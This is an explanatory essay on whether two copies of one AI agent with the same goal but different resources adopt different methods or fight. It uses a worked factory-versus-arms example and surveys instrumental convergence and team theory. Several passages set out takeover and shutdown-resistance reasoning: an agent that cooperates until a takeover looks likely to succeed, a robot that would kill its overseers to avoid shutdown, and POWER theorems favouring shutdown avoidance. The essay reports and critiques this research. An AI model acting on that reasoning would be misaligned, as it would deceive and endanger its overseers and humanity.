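# AI agents with the same final goal and different resources: whether their methods diverge and whether they fight

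## The question and a worked case

An AI agent is a software system that pursues goals by predicting the results of its possible actions and taking the one that best serves those goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, lists the ease of copying software among the fundamental facts about the technology, because a developer that has paid once to train a system can then run millions of instances of it. Copies of one agent can therefore end up in different places with different resources. Suppose one copy controls factories, another controls weapons, and both have the same final goal. Will they use different methods, and if so, will they fight?

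Three claims are easy to confuse here: that an agent's resources (the physical means it controls, such as plant, energy, computers and weapons) change its methods, that its final goal stays the same while its methods change, and that different methods produce conflict. None of these implies the others. A surgeon and an anaesthetist use different methods on the same patient without fighting, while two burglars who use identical methods may fight if they target the same house. An agent's goal can also change while its resources stay the same, for instance when a developer retrains it. So "the copies will fight" does not follow from "the copy with the weapons will behave differently".

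Two copies are in conflict, in the everyday sense used here, when one destroys, seizes or blocks what the other controls, whatever the cause. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses "conflict" only for agents with different goals that fail to cooperate, and "miscoordination" for agents that fail to cooperate even though they share a goal. That division is sensible for a taxonomy, but it would settle the present question by definition, because two agents with the same goal could never be in conflict.

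### Goals, policies and the split

A final goal, also called a terminal goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to reach the final goal. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a shopper who wants chocolate, and therefore wants to drive to the supermarket, and therefore wants the car keys. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the supermarket's chocolate, the shopper puts the keys down and phones for a chocolate pizza. The shopper now has different instrumental goals but the same final goal.

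The same essay gives a bare mathematical version. An ideal decision-maker needs a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function U that assigns a number to each outcome, and a table of probabilities P(O | A) for each outcome O given each action A. It then computes the expected utility of every action,

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A), summed over all outcomes O,

and takes the action with the highest result. In the essay's example someone has a sister with pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death utility 0. With penicillin she survives with probability 0.9, without it with probability 0.3, so giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 against 0.3, and the sibling gives it. If the sibling came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the probabilities would reverse and so would the choice, with the utility function untouched.

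U represents the final goal. Instrumental goals come from the available actions and the probabilities of their results, and resources can change both. An agent that gains a factory can take new actions, and some of its old actions now have different likely results. Whether its best action also changes depends on the specific probabilities and utilities.

A policy, or method, is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation it may face. The split is the moment when two copies of one agent begin to act separately, each with its own resources and information. Just after the split, the copies have identical code, which could be described as a single rule with one branch for factories and another for arsenals. Each copy then meets only the situations at its own site. Its policy is the branch it uses, so the two copies' policies may differ.

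### Bostrom's two theses

Much of the writing on what AI agents will do with resources starts from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated two theses. One of them, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. In one deliberately odd example, an extremely capable system wants only to count the grains of sand on one island. The thesis is about what is possible and does not imply that developers could easily give a system whatever goal they liked. For the question of the two copies, it only rules out the objection that a very clever agent could not care solely about solar panels.

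In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argued that certain means would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a great variety of goals and in "a wide range of situations". Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. His candidates were self-preservation, the preservation of one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

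The instrumental convergence thesis does not answer the question about the copies, because it is about different goals that lead to similar means. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of one agent that wants diamonds and another that wants paperclips. The two end products have almost nothing in common, yet both agents need to move energy about efficiently, and the best technology for doing so is probably much the same for both. The article's test for convergence is to take a great many possible goals, find the best policy for each, and check whether a large share of those policies (90 per cent, an arbitrary threshold) falls into one class, such as "acquire more energy". The split copies have only one goal between them, so the test does not address whether their different situations lead to different means.

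The more formal studies also vary the agent's goal, rather than holding it fixed and varying the agent's resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow specifies a decision, draws the agent's desires at random, and asks which choices then become more likely than chance. Gallow chose this design partly because there seemed to be no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, likewise represents ignorance of an agent's goals with a randomly generated utility function.

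Methods can converge at one level of description and diverge at another. Two copies of an agent could agree on every item of Bostrom's list and still do entirely different work. Getting more energy may serve nearly every goal, but with the same goal, an agent on a coalfield would dig and an agent on a river would build a dam. Arbital makes the related point that "acquire resources" is a hard strategy to beat, while the more specific "acquire resources by mining them using pickaxes" very probably has a better alternative.

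Bostrom's wording allows for this, since the thesis covers only "a wide range of situations". Elsewhere in the paper, he says that the usefulness of a cognitive ability depends on an agent's situation as well as its goals. Gallow gives a counterexample to the thesis without that qualification. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for hoarded resources or advanced technology, because getting them would delay the milk.

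The thesis has another gap that matters for the copies. Bostrom moved from "having this would help" to "agents are likely to pursue it". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit, and argues that the second is much harder to establish. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other things, such as fairness and the welfare of others. In Gallow's example, being a billionaire would be useful, but becoming one takes more time than the wealth is worth to Gallow, and the attempt might fail.

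Thorstad's objection depends on an agent having several goals, but an agent that wants only panels has no scruples to weigh against them. Gallow's objection applies to such an agent in full. Each copy would be better off with the other's equipment as well as its own, but whether either tries to get it depends on how many panels it would give up in the attempt.

Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that agents pursue power by default, but doubts how much it predicts, because ranking an agent's options by the power they give sometimes requires knowing something about its final goals. That difficulty doesn't arise with the two copies, because we know their goal and can work out their conduct from it rather than guess from what most goals would recommend.

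### Does the goal stay put?

The remaining claim is that the final goal stays the same while methods change. Bostrom argued that an agent has an instrumental reason to protect its final goals from change, because an agent that still wants panels next month will do more to achieve that goal than one that has come to want something else. His argument applies only to final goals, and he expected intelligent agents to change their subgoals routinely as they learn.

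Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute the claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. If they are right, instrumental rationality alone will not make two copies keep the goal they shared at the split. Something else would have to, such as the way their developers built them.

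Bostrom also suggested that, for some purposes, agents that can duplicate themselves might be counted as "teleological threads", distinguished by their final values rather than by their bodies, memories or abilities. Two copies with the same goal would then be a single thread in two places. This way of counting assumes that the copies still have the same goal, which needs to be checked.

### The running case

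A numerical example makes this easier to follow. Its figures are invented and simple enough to check by hand.

An AI runs two sites. Its operators cut it into two copies and put each copy in charge of one site. Both copies want as many solar panels as possible after 100 days. The factory copy has a good production line and a small workshop for guard drones, and the arms copy has the reverse. If a copy gives its whole day to one product, it makes the following:

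| | Solar panels per day | Guard drones per day |
|---|---|---|
| Factory copy | 12 | 4 |
| Arms copy | 4 | 8 |

Each copy can split its day between panels and drones in any proportion. For example, a factory copy that spends a quarter of the day on drones finishes with 9 panels and 1 drone.

Raiders visit both sites every day and steal all the panels a site has made that day unless at least 2 drones guard it. Guarding uses the drones up, so each site needs 2 new ones every day to stay safe. Either copy's drones can guard either site. Panels that survive their first day are safe from then on, and stolen panels do not count.

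The final score is the number of panels on day 100. Drones don't count toward it, because both copies want them only for the panels they save. According to the glossary entry *terminal vs instrumental*, adding up instrumental values along a chain of causes may count the same good twice, and a tally of "panels plus drones" would do that.

The case leaves out a good deal. Neither copy can use its output to build a second factory, the raiders never grow stronger, and at first both copies know all the figures. None of these conditions would hold for real agents, so they are the ones to relax later. Each copy can still do both jobs, but not equally well, and no site can ignore either job, which is what makes the question interesting.

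"As many solar panels as possible" still has two readings. An agent with a shared-outcome goal wants as many panels as possible, regardless of who produces them or at which site. An agent with an own-results goal wants as many panels of its own as possible. Philosophers call the second kind of goal indexical, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* reports Philip Pettit's test for the corresponding kind of reason, which is that nobody can state it in full without a pronoun that refers back to the agent. Two copies with the same shared-outcome goal are in what game theorists call a common-payoff game, where every outcome is worth the same to both. Two copies with own-results goals may not be in such a game, even if their goals are worded identically. The running case uses the shared-outcome reading except where a change of goal is the point. Which reading would fit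 real systems is an open question. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), a study of when AI agents coordinate, notes that it isn't even clear whether agents will draw a strict line between themselves and others.

To judge whether these two copies will fight, a reader has to answer four questions in order. The first is what each copy does alone, which is the baseline for measuring what cooperation adds. The second is what the two do if they can plan together. A joint plan assumes that both want the same result, so the third question is whether their goals are identical, both on the day of the split and after months apart. Even copies with identical goals have to act on each other's reports and promises, so the fourth is whether they can keep trusting each other.

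## How resources change what each agent does alone

The expected-utility rule needs only one addition to show how resources can change an agent's method. Write r for the resources an agent starts with. They determine which policies the agent can carry out, a set Π(r), and how likely each outcome O is under a given policy π. The agent's best policy is whichever member of Π(r) gives the highest value of

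V(π, r) = Σ U(O) × P(O | π, r), summed over all outcomes O.

The utility function U does not depend on an agent's resources r, but two copies with the same goal and different resources face different maximisation problems, so their best choices may differ.

Agents with different resources can also have the same best policy. Gaining equipment changes an agent's best policy only if an option that the equipment adds or improves becomes better than the previous best one. Losing equipment changes it only if the previous best option depended on that equipment. Suppose the raiders in the running case did not raid on Sundays. Both copies would then use the same method, spending all of Sunday on panels, even though one site would make 12 and the other 4.

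William James contrasted iron filings with Romeo in a passage reproduced in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*. Filings drawn toward a magnet press uselessly against a card in their way, but Romeo climbs the wall between him and Juliet, changing his path to reach the same end. *Discovering Agents* (2022) uses much the same idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock may be in exactly the right place to block a stream, but it isn't an agent, because it would sit there whatever the effect. By this definition, a copy that would run an arsenal just as it runs a factory, whatever the results, is hardly an agent.

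### The two copies without contact

Suppose that the copies cannot communicate or send each other anything. Take a copy that can make p panels or g drones in a full day. Its 2 guard drones take up 2/g of the day and the rest goes to panels, so

panels per day = p × (1 − 2/g).

Each copy needs 2 drones a day. The factory copy can build 4 a day, so it spends half the day on drones and makes 6 panels in the other half. The arms copy can build 8 a day, so it spends a quarter of the day on drones and makes 3 panels in the remaining time. Over 100 days they make 600 and 300 panels. The total of 900 is the baseline for measuring what they would gain by dividing the work. Neither can do better alone, because a day with fewer than 2 drones yields nothing and a third drone saves no extra panels.

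The copy with the weapons plant spends less time on weapons because it makes them quickly. Anyone inferring the copies' goals from their timetables would think the factory copy was more warlike.

The share of the day spent on drones, 2/g, does not depend on p. If the factory copy's panel line doubled in speed to 24 a day, the copy would still spend half its time on drones and would finish with 12 panels instead of 6. So the large factory has no effect on method here, although it is the most obvious difference between the sites. The methods differ only because the drone workshops can make 4 drones a day at one site and 8 at the other.

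### When the methods converge again

So far neither copy can alter its equipment. Suppose now that the factory copy can stop all work for 10 days and rebuild its workshop to make 8 drones a day. Afterwards it needs only a quarter of each day for drones and makes 9 panels. With T days available, the rebuild pays if

9(T − 10) > 6T, which means T > 30.

| Days available | Panels without the rebuild | Panels with the rebuild |
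|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 90 |
| 30 | 180 | 180 |
| 60 | 360 | 450 |
| 100 | 600 | 810 |

The factory copy rebuilds because it has all 100 days left. From day 11 it divides its time as the arms copy does, with a quarter on drones and three quarters on panels, although it makes three times as many panels. If it had received the same offer with 25 days left, it would have declined and kept its old method.

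The output lost during conversion matters as much as the time horizon. Over T days, a stoppage of c days that raises daily output from a to b increases total output only if c is less than T × (1 − a/b). Over 100 days, the factory copy would accept a stoppage of up to 33 days to go from 6 panels a day to 9. Suppose the arms copy could rebuild its panel line to match the factory's 12 a day, which would take it from 3 panels a day to 9. It would accept up to 66 days, because it loses only half as many panels each idle day. If both rebuilds took 50 days, the copies would choose differently despite having the same goal and deadline. The arms copy would rebuild, because it would make 450 panels instead of 300, while the factory copy would keep its current line, because rebuilding would reduce its total from 600 to 450.

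If both rebuilds took 10 days, both copies would go ahead and the two sites would become identical. So their methods stay different only if resources are hard to convert or the time horizon is short.

Impatience has the same effect as a short horizon. Bostrom noted that even an agent without rivals might decline to develop a technology if it valued later results much less than earlier ones (a very high discount rate). Suppose an agent with no deadline values each day's panels at a fraction γ of the previous day's. It would accept the 10-day rebuild only if 9 × γ¹⁰ exceeds 6, which requires γ above about 0.96. The two copies do not discount, because only the total on day 100 counts.

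### A model in which resources decide the available actions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models this situation much more generally. It divides the world into regions, each in some state. At every step the agent allocates its resources among the regions, and the resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. Actions can consume, preserve or produce resources, which include techniques as well as matter and energy. Halting requires no resources, so it is always possible. The agent adds up the utility of every region's final state and chooses the best strategy that its starting resources make feasible. Two copies of the agent with the same utility function but different starting resources therefore choose from different sets of strategies.

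Benson-Tilsen and Soares asked when an agent would interfere with a region whose condition does not matter to it. They define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in one region that ties up some resources, permanently loses none, and yields new ones, such as making solar panels, which uses energy at first and later recovers it. If a cheap lunch in such a region would supply the resources for a better plan than any the agent could manage without them, then every optimal strategy includes some resource-producing action in that region. The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, provided it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

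The theorem requires a cheap lunch to be compatible with the rest of the plan, meaning that it uses only resources the plan leaves free. The same opportunity can therefore be a cheap lunch for one copy but not for the other, even though they share a goal. A copy with idle generators can start at once, while a copy with no spare generators has to give something up first.

The paper's toy world, the Bit Universe, shows how what an agent starts with can change what it does. Each region is a string of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible and values them more in some regions than in others. Suppose there is a 1 in a low-value region, a 0 in a high-value region, and nothing else. The agent burns the 1 and uses the energy to flip the 0. If there is also a 0 in a medium-value region, the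 agent burns that instead and leaves the original 1 alone. Its goal is the same, but the extra bit lets it keep a 1 it would otherwise have burned. More broadly, it behaves the same way in both cases, turning what it can into 1s and using the rest as fuel.

The Bit Universe has no deadline, however. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove their results about it partly by adding actions to the end of a finished strategy and noting that the total goes up. A copy on day 100 cannot add actions this way. They also assume an agent that always finds the true optimum, and they concede that the model handles other agents only if the agent can already predict the results of its actions in regions where others live. The model provides good support for the claim that resources determine which actions are available to an agent. Its support for convergence is strongest for agents with plenty of time.

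### Weak and strong agents with one goal

Bostrom argued that the value of acquiring more resources depends on an agent's position. He expected a superintelligence without rivals to spread through space because self-replicating probes would let it gain more resources while using very few. Agents without such technology, he wrote, may often find that acquiring more resources uses up more than it yields. The factory copy facing a 50-day rebuild is a small example of this. And if competitors have already secured everything within reach, a latecomer may have nothing left to colonise. Bostrom used the sea squirt to show that the value of intelligence also depends on an agent's situation. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, which it has little further use for.

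Bostrom gives a more alarming case in his conclusion. An agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as that gets it the most digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Bostrom meant this as a warning against relying on an agent's instrumental reasons to keep it safe. It is also an argument that a weak agent and a strong one can behave in opposite ways with the same goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cooperation gets the agent 100 units of what it wants, while a takeover gets it 1,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent will then attack only once its chance of success exceeds 10 per cent. Someone who saw it only before that point could easily mistake its cooperation for goodwill.

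Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise conclude that their agent trades only while it gains more from trade than it would from force or other means. They grant that trade may well be the easiest course for a machine not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

*Toy model* is an essay about robots that push boxes onto a marked square. One robot shares its weaker overseers' goal of getting exactly one box onto the square. The essay concludes that this robot would still kill the overseers if it were strong enough to do so without risk, because they might shut it down before it finished. The essay calls behaviour in its simple settings "very situational" and says that instrumental convergence is generally much stronger in richer and more competitive environments. The second claim is plausible, but the essay asserts it more than demonstrates it, since it does not model the negotiations that a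 crowded environment would involve.

Bostrom's argument does not carry over directly to the arms copy. The pi-calculator would lose nothing it cares about if humanity disappeared, except humanity's help. The arms copy, however, wants panels wherever they are, so damage to the factory copy's output would set back its own goal.

Having fewer resources can also make an agent more aggressive. *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?* (De Courson and Nettle, 2021) models agents that can cooperate with or exploit one another, and that suffer severe damage if their resources fall below a threshold. Each agent responds to its current resources and to the behaviour of those around it, rather than having a fixed character. For agents close to the threshold, the best action is to exploit others, even when punishment is likely and severe, because a successful theft is the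 quickest way to reach safety and punishment does not make a desperate position much worse. *Desperation and inequality increase stealing*, an experiment with human volunteers, found that falling below a threshold had the same effect, even with only a small cash bonus at stake.

The running case also has a threshold. If the factory copy's workshop could make only 2 drones a day, guarding would take the whole day and leave no panels to guard. It would then lose nothing by stopping work, so it would accept the 10-day rebuild with as few as 11 days left, while the ordinary factory copy needs more than 30. An agent may take drastic measures because it is strong enough to get away with them or because its present position is worthless. Agents in between may have the most to gain from carrying on.

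### How far convergence reaches

If position matters this much when the goal is known, the claim that some means suit nearly every goal in nearly every position needs a careful defence. Gallow looked for such means by asking what an ideally rational agent with random desires would do, and found that it is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, that lead to more choices later and, in many decisions, that preserve its present desires. Gallow found no general bias toward acquiring resources, surviving, or improving one's technology or intelligence.

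The biases can also be small. In one illustration, three options differ in how much they leave to chance, and the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. The bias toward options that leave more choices for later can also work against survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it lives, face the same choice again. An agent with random desires that picks a long-term plan and sticks to it will probably play, because more of the possible plans begin with roulette than with safety.

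Gallow proves that in a one-off choice between two plans, random desires are equally likely to favour either one, which gives the factory copy a 50 per cent chance of rebuilding. Yet a copy that wants panels and has 100 days will certainly rebuild, because rebuilding yields 810 panels instead of 600. The theorem shows how little anyone can predict from rationality alone, and it does not count against predictions from a known goal. It also relies on the strong assumption that an agent's desire for one possible world is no guide to its desire for any other, so the agent might love a world with 600 panels and hate one with 601. Goals of the form "as much as possible of something" are much more regular, and extra resources are useful for them far more often.

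Tarsney reaches a result more favourable to convergence by defining an agent's power as the set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If it expands the set in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would even give something up to get it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so these comparisons seldom apply. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict, from such weak assumptions about goals, which one an agent is more likely to choose.

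Only the factory copy can make 10 panels in a day, and only the arms copy can make 7 drones, so neither menu includes the other and inclusion cannot rank the two sites. They are easy to rank once the goal is known. For an agent that wants panels, the factory site is worth 6 a day and the arms site 3, while an agent that wanted drones would do better with the arms site. A rebuilt factory site, with a capacity of 12 panels or 8 drones, would include both of the old menus, and hardly any agent would turn it down if it required no work. But rebuilding takes 10 days of work, so the decision again depends on the goal and the deadline.

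Tarsney thinks convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost at will. It may reveal little about agents in a world of many powers, where seeking power is risky and closes off other attractive options. The conversion calculation gives a similar result. Both copies soon have the same equipment and use the same method if conversion is easy, but their different starting positions keep their equipment and methods different if it is hard.

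One person can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. In one example, friends order a pizza together. They all like the same toppings, and each would go along with any suggestion from the others, so each has absolute power over the pizza. People become rivals for power when they want different things and will not defer to each other.

Thorstad criticises a different formal argument, a set of theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues on which most later work of this kind builds. Turner and colleagues define POWER, a measure of how well placed an agent is, on average, to achieve a wide range of goals from a given state:

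POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here s is the state, γ the discount rate, V* the value of acting optimally from s onward, and R(s) the reward for already being in s. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes what the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. The theorems compare states by shuffling the rewards among them. For most shuffles, a state that leaves more options open has at least as much POWER as one that leaves fewer. Shutdown leaves only one option, so under most shuffles the agent does better by avoiding it.

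Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it can do only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most shuffles favour going there. Designers could then make agents safe just by telling them about Dreamland. A defender might answer that any sensible agent would see the Dreamland states as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with that answer but points out that accepting it means giving up the method of counting options, which was the reason for expecting agents to resist shutdown.

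Thorstad also argues that shuffled values are a poor guide to how an agent with values of its own will behave. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her doesn't have that preference by luck, even if adding more crimes to the options means that most shufflings of their values would favor a crime. This is a good reason not to use POWER to predict what the two copies will do, since a site could score well on average across all goals and still be a poor place to make panels.

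### The level of description

Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare predicting a very capable agent to playing against a very strong chess program. The human player cannot predict the program's next move but can be confident that it will win. Bostrom likewise claimed that agents would predictably pursue the convergent instrumental values, but not that anyone could predict their specific actions.

In the running case, even the choice of which resource to acquire depends on what a copy already has. Suppose each copy can have one free upgrade, either machinery that adds one panel a day to its capacity or machinery that adds one drone a day. Its daily output of panels changes as follows:

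| | Output now | With the panel upgrade | With the drone upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory copy | 6 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Arms copy | 3 | 3.75 | 3.1 |

Both copies acquire resources by accepting an upgrade, but the factory copy takes the drone machinery and the arms copy takes the panel machinery. Their methods therefore converge when described only as resource-seeking, but diverge when described by which resources each copy takes.

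Which description is more useful depends on what is scarce. If there is one of each machine, the copies want different machines and do not compete. If both machines need electricity from the same overloaded line, both copies want that electricity, though they would use it for different things.

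## How agents that can plan together divide the work

Suppose the two copies can talk freely and believe each other, and both have the shared-outcome goal, so a panel counts the same whichever site makes it. Marschak's *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) began the formal study of such groups, and he later developed the theory with Roy Radner. In *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. The two copies fit this definition, since one decides how the factory spends its day and the other does the same for the arms plant.

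Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, described team members as a set of computers, joined by channels of limited capacity, that a systems engineer programs to get the most output from the whole system. This description suits software even better than people. Groves and Radner left aside what would induce each manager to follow the program. Team theory is the study of how well agents can do when none of them needs persuading.

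With a shared-outcome goal, the copies are in a common-payoff game. The best joint plan in such a game is always a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing its own action alone. If one copy could do better that way, the change would raise the payoff for both, so the plan would not have been the best. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) repeat this result in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* and call it Marschak and Radner's "obvious point".

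### The joint plan

To find the best plan for the running case, start with what a drone costs in panels. The factory copy can make 12 panels or 4 drones in a day, so each drone costs it 3 panels. The arms copy can make 4 panels or 8 drones, so each drone costs it half a panel. Together the sites need 4 drones a day. If the factory copy makes d of them and the arms copy makes the rest,

total panels per day = (12 − 3d) + (4 − (4 − d)/2) = 14 − 2.5d.

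The total is highest when d is zero. The arms copy spends half its day making all 4 drones, 2 of which it sends to the factory, and the other half making 2 panels. The factory copy makes 12 panels and no drones. Together they make 14 panels a day instead of 9, or 1,400 over the 100 days instead of 900. Abandoning the arms site to the raiders would be worse, because only the factory's 12 panels would survive.

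Economists call this principle comparative advantage. It depends on what each producer gives up to make a good, not on who makes it faster. If the factory's workshop could also make 8 drones a day, the factory copy would be at least as good as its partner at both jobs. But it would give up 1.5 panels for each drone, while the arms copy would give up only half a panel, so the arms copy would still make all the drones.

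Under this plan, the arms copy's output falls from 3 panels to 2, while the factory copy's rises from 6 to 12. A copy with a shared-outcome goal needs no compensation for producing less.

Planning together also changes which resources are worth having. When the copies worked alone, the factory copy gained 210 panels by stopping for 10 days to rebuild its drone workshop, and this rebuild made the two copies' methods converge. As part of the team, the factory copy makes no drones, so a faster workshop adds nothing. Stopping to rebuild it would lose the team 110 panels, because the arms copy would make only 3 panels a day on its own, instead of the 14 the two usually make together.

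The same reversal occurs with the free upgrades from the solo case. Each row below gives the team's daily output if one copy receives a machine that adds one panel or one drone a day to its capacity.

| Copy that receives the machine | Team output now | With the panel upgrade | With the drone upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory copy | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| Arms copy | 14 | 14.5 | 14.2 |

When each copy worked alone, the factory copy wanted the drone machine and the arms copy wanted the panel machine. Now that they can plan together, the panel machine is the better one at either site. If only one panel machine exists, the copies don't need to compete for it, because both prefer the result of 15 when the factory copy has it to the 14.5 when the arms copy does.

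### More cooperation, more difference

When working alone, the factory copy spent 50 per cent of its day on drones and the arms copy spent 25 per cent. When they work together, the factory copy spends no time on drones and the arms copy spends 50 per cent of its day on them, so the gap doubles and reverses direction.

The arms site doubles its weapons output, and the factory stops making weapons. Together they still make 4 drones a day, and half of the arms copy's drones now protect its partner. To an outsider, this change could look like preparation for war. But in this example the copies' methods differ most when they are cooperating fully, so a difference in method is not by itself evidence of conflict.

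The gain from cooperation comes entirely from the difference in resources. If both sites could make 12 panels or 8 drones a day, each copy would make 9 panels working alone, and no division of the drone work would raise the total above 18.

The copies can do all of this while running the same program. Emmons and colleagues discuss programmers who must write the rules for several agents before knowing which agent will end up where. They compare this to the "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules for a society without knowing their own place in it. They expect this situation to be common among AI systems that share source code.

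### Do the copies value the same positions?

In 2022 Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, and Simon Suo published early formal experiments on how two agents' goals affect the value they place on each other's positions. Their agents, called H (for human) and A (for AI), move around a 3×3 grid. Each can stand on any of the 9 cells, even one the other occupies, which gives 81 joint states.

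The experiments extend Turner and colleagues' measure, POWER, to two agents. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a pair of reward functions, one for each agent. Each function assigns every joint state a random reward between 0 and 1.
2. Train H to do as well as possible while A moves at random.
3. Freeze H's policy, and train A to do as well as possible against it.
4. Run the two policies together and record what each agent gets from every starting state.

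The formula for H's POWER at a state is the single-agent formula with the optimal value V* replaced by V_H, the value H actually obtains from that state onward. A's POWER uses V_A in the same way.

When the agents always had identical reward functions, their POWER was perfectly correlated across the 81 states. H valued central positions, which leave more moves open, for its partner as well as for itself. H's POWER was slightly higher with A in the centre and H in a corner (0.9206) than with the positions reversed (0.9139).

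When the reward functions were independent, the correlation fell to about −0.5, and H did best when it was in the centre and A was in a corner. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". When they mixed the two conditions, the correlation stayed negative until the agents had identical rewards in about a fifth of the draws, although that figure depends on how they did the mixing.

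The perfect correlation follows from the set-up and would hold on any grid. Both agents act at the same moment, arrive in the same joint state and receive the same reward, so V_H and V_A are equal at every state for every draw, whatever policies the agents follow. Their averages over the draws are therefore equal too. The same reasoning applies to the factory and arms copies, which have a single known goal. Every arrangement of their equipment is worth the same to both, so they agree about who should get the panel machine, provided both assess each arrangement correctly. An agent with imperfect information about its partner may not do so.

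The result for independent goals is weaker evidence about separate agents than it may appear, because each reward in the model depends on both agents' positions. Whenever A moves, the rewards available to H change. Two agents that cared only about their own cells would not have this reason to care where the other was.

Freezing one partner while the other learns is a more serious limitation. H learns as though A were a fixed part of the environment, and A then learns with complete knowledge of what H will do. This probably explains why H's POWER was higher with A in the centre, since A was the agent that had learned to use its options alongside a partner. Harris and Suo adopted the procedure because two agents learning together can settle into any of several equilibria, which would leave POWER without a single value. But real partners also have to choose among equilibria, and two copies of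 one system would presumably learn at the same speed.

Harris and Suo also tested agents with independent goals in a 31-cell maze. When the agents could not share a cell, short-sighted agents became less opposed because both did better by keeping apart, but far-sighted agents became more opposed because A could trap H in a dead end. Harris and Suo describe their findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples.

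### Two equally good plans

Agents with identical goals can still fail to coordinate. Suppose the arms copy can deliver the factory's 2 drones to the north gate or the south gate, and the factory copy has to send a cart to one of the gates. The table gives the day's total number of panels, which is the payoff to both copies.

| | Factory copy collects at north gate | Factory copy collects at south gate |
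|---|---|---|
| Arms copy delivers to north gate | 14 | 2 |
| Arms copy delivers to south gate | 2 | 14 |

If they choose different gates, the raiders take all 12 of the factory's panels and only the arms site's 2 survive. Neither copy has a reason to prefer one gate. If they can't communicate and each tosses a coin, they average 8 panels a day, fewer than the 9 they would make by ignoring each other. The joint plan is worth attempting only if they choose the same gate more than 7 times in 12.

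Unequal resources can remove this kind of tie. Emmons and colleagues describe two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and the other going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis take different groups and 1 if they both go the same way. If the taxis are identical, there are two best plans, and choosing by coin toss gives an average payoff of 1.5. If one taxi has only a permit to enter the workplace and the other has only a permit to enter the residential area, there is a single best plan, and each taxi can work out its part alone. In the running case, the equipment also determines who makes the drones, but not which gate to use.

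Researchers have studied the problem with agents that train separately and then meet. In one experiment in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), two agents choose among ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. One lever gives 0.9 points and the others give 1.0. Agents that trained in the ordinary way, with a regular partner, scored 1.0 in training but failed entirely with strangers, because each pair had settled on its own lever. Agents whose training discouraged arbitrary choices took the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, and succeeded with both partners and strangers. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn to swerve left or right to avoid each other, and that crash half the time if they trained separately.

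An agent might predict what its copy will do by asking what it would do itself. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with thirteen language models in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*. They told each model that the other player was running the same model, and allowed no communication. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium. Copies generally did well when they needed to choose the same action. When they needed to choose different ones, several of the smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5, because both copies tended to reason to the same choice. The two hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above 0 in nearly every kind of game.

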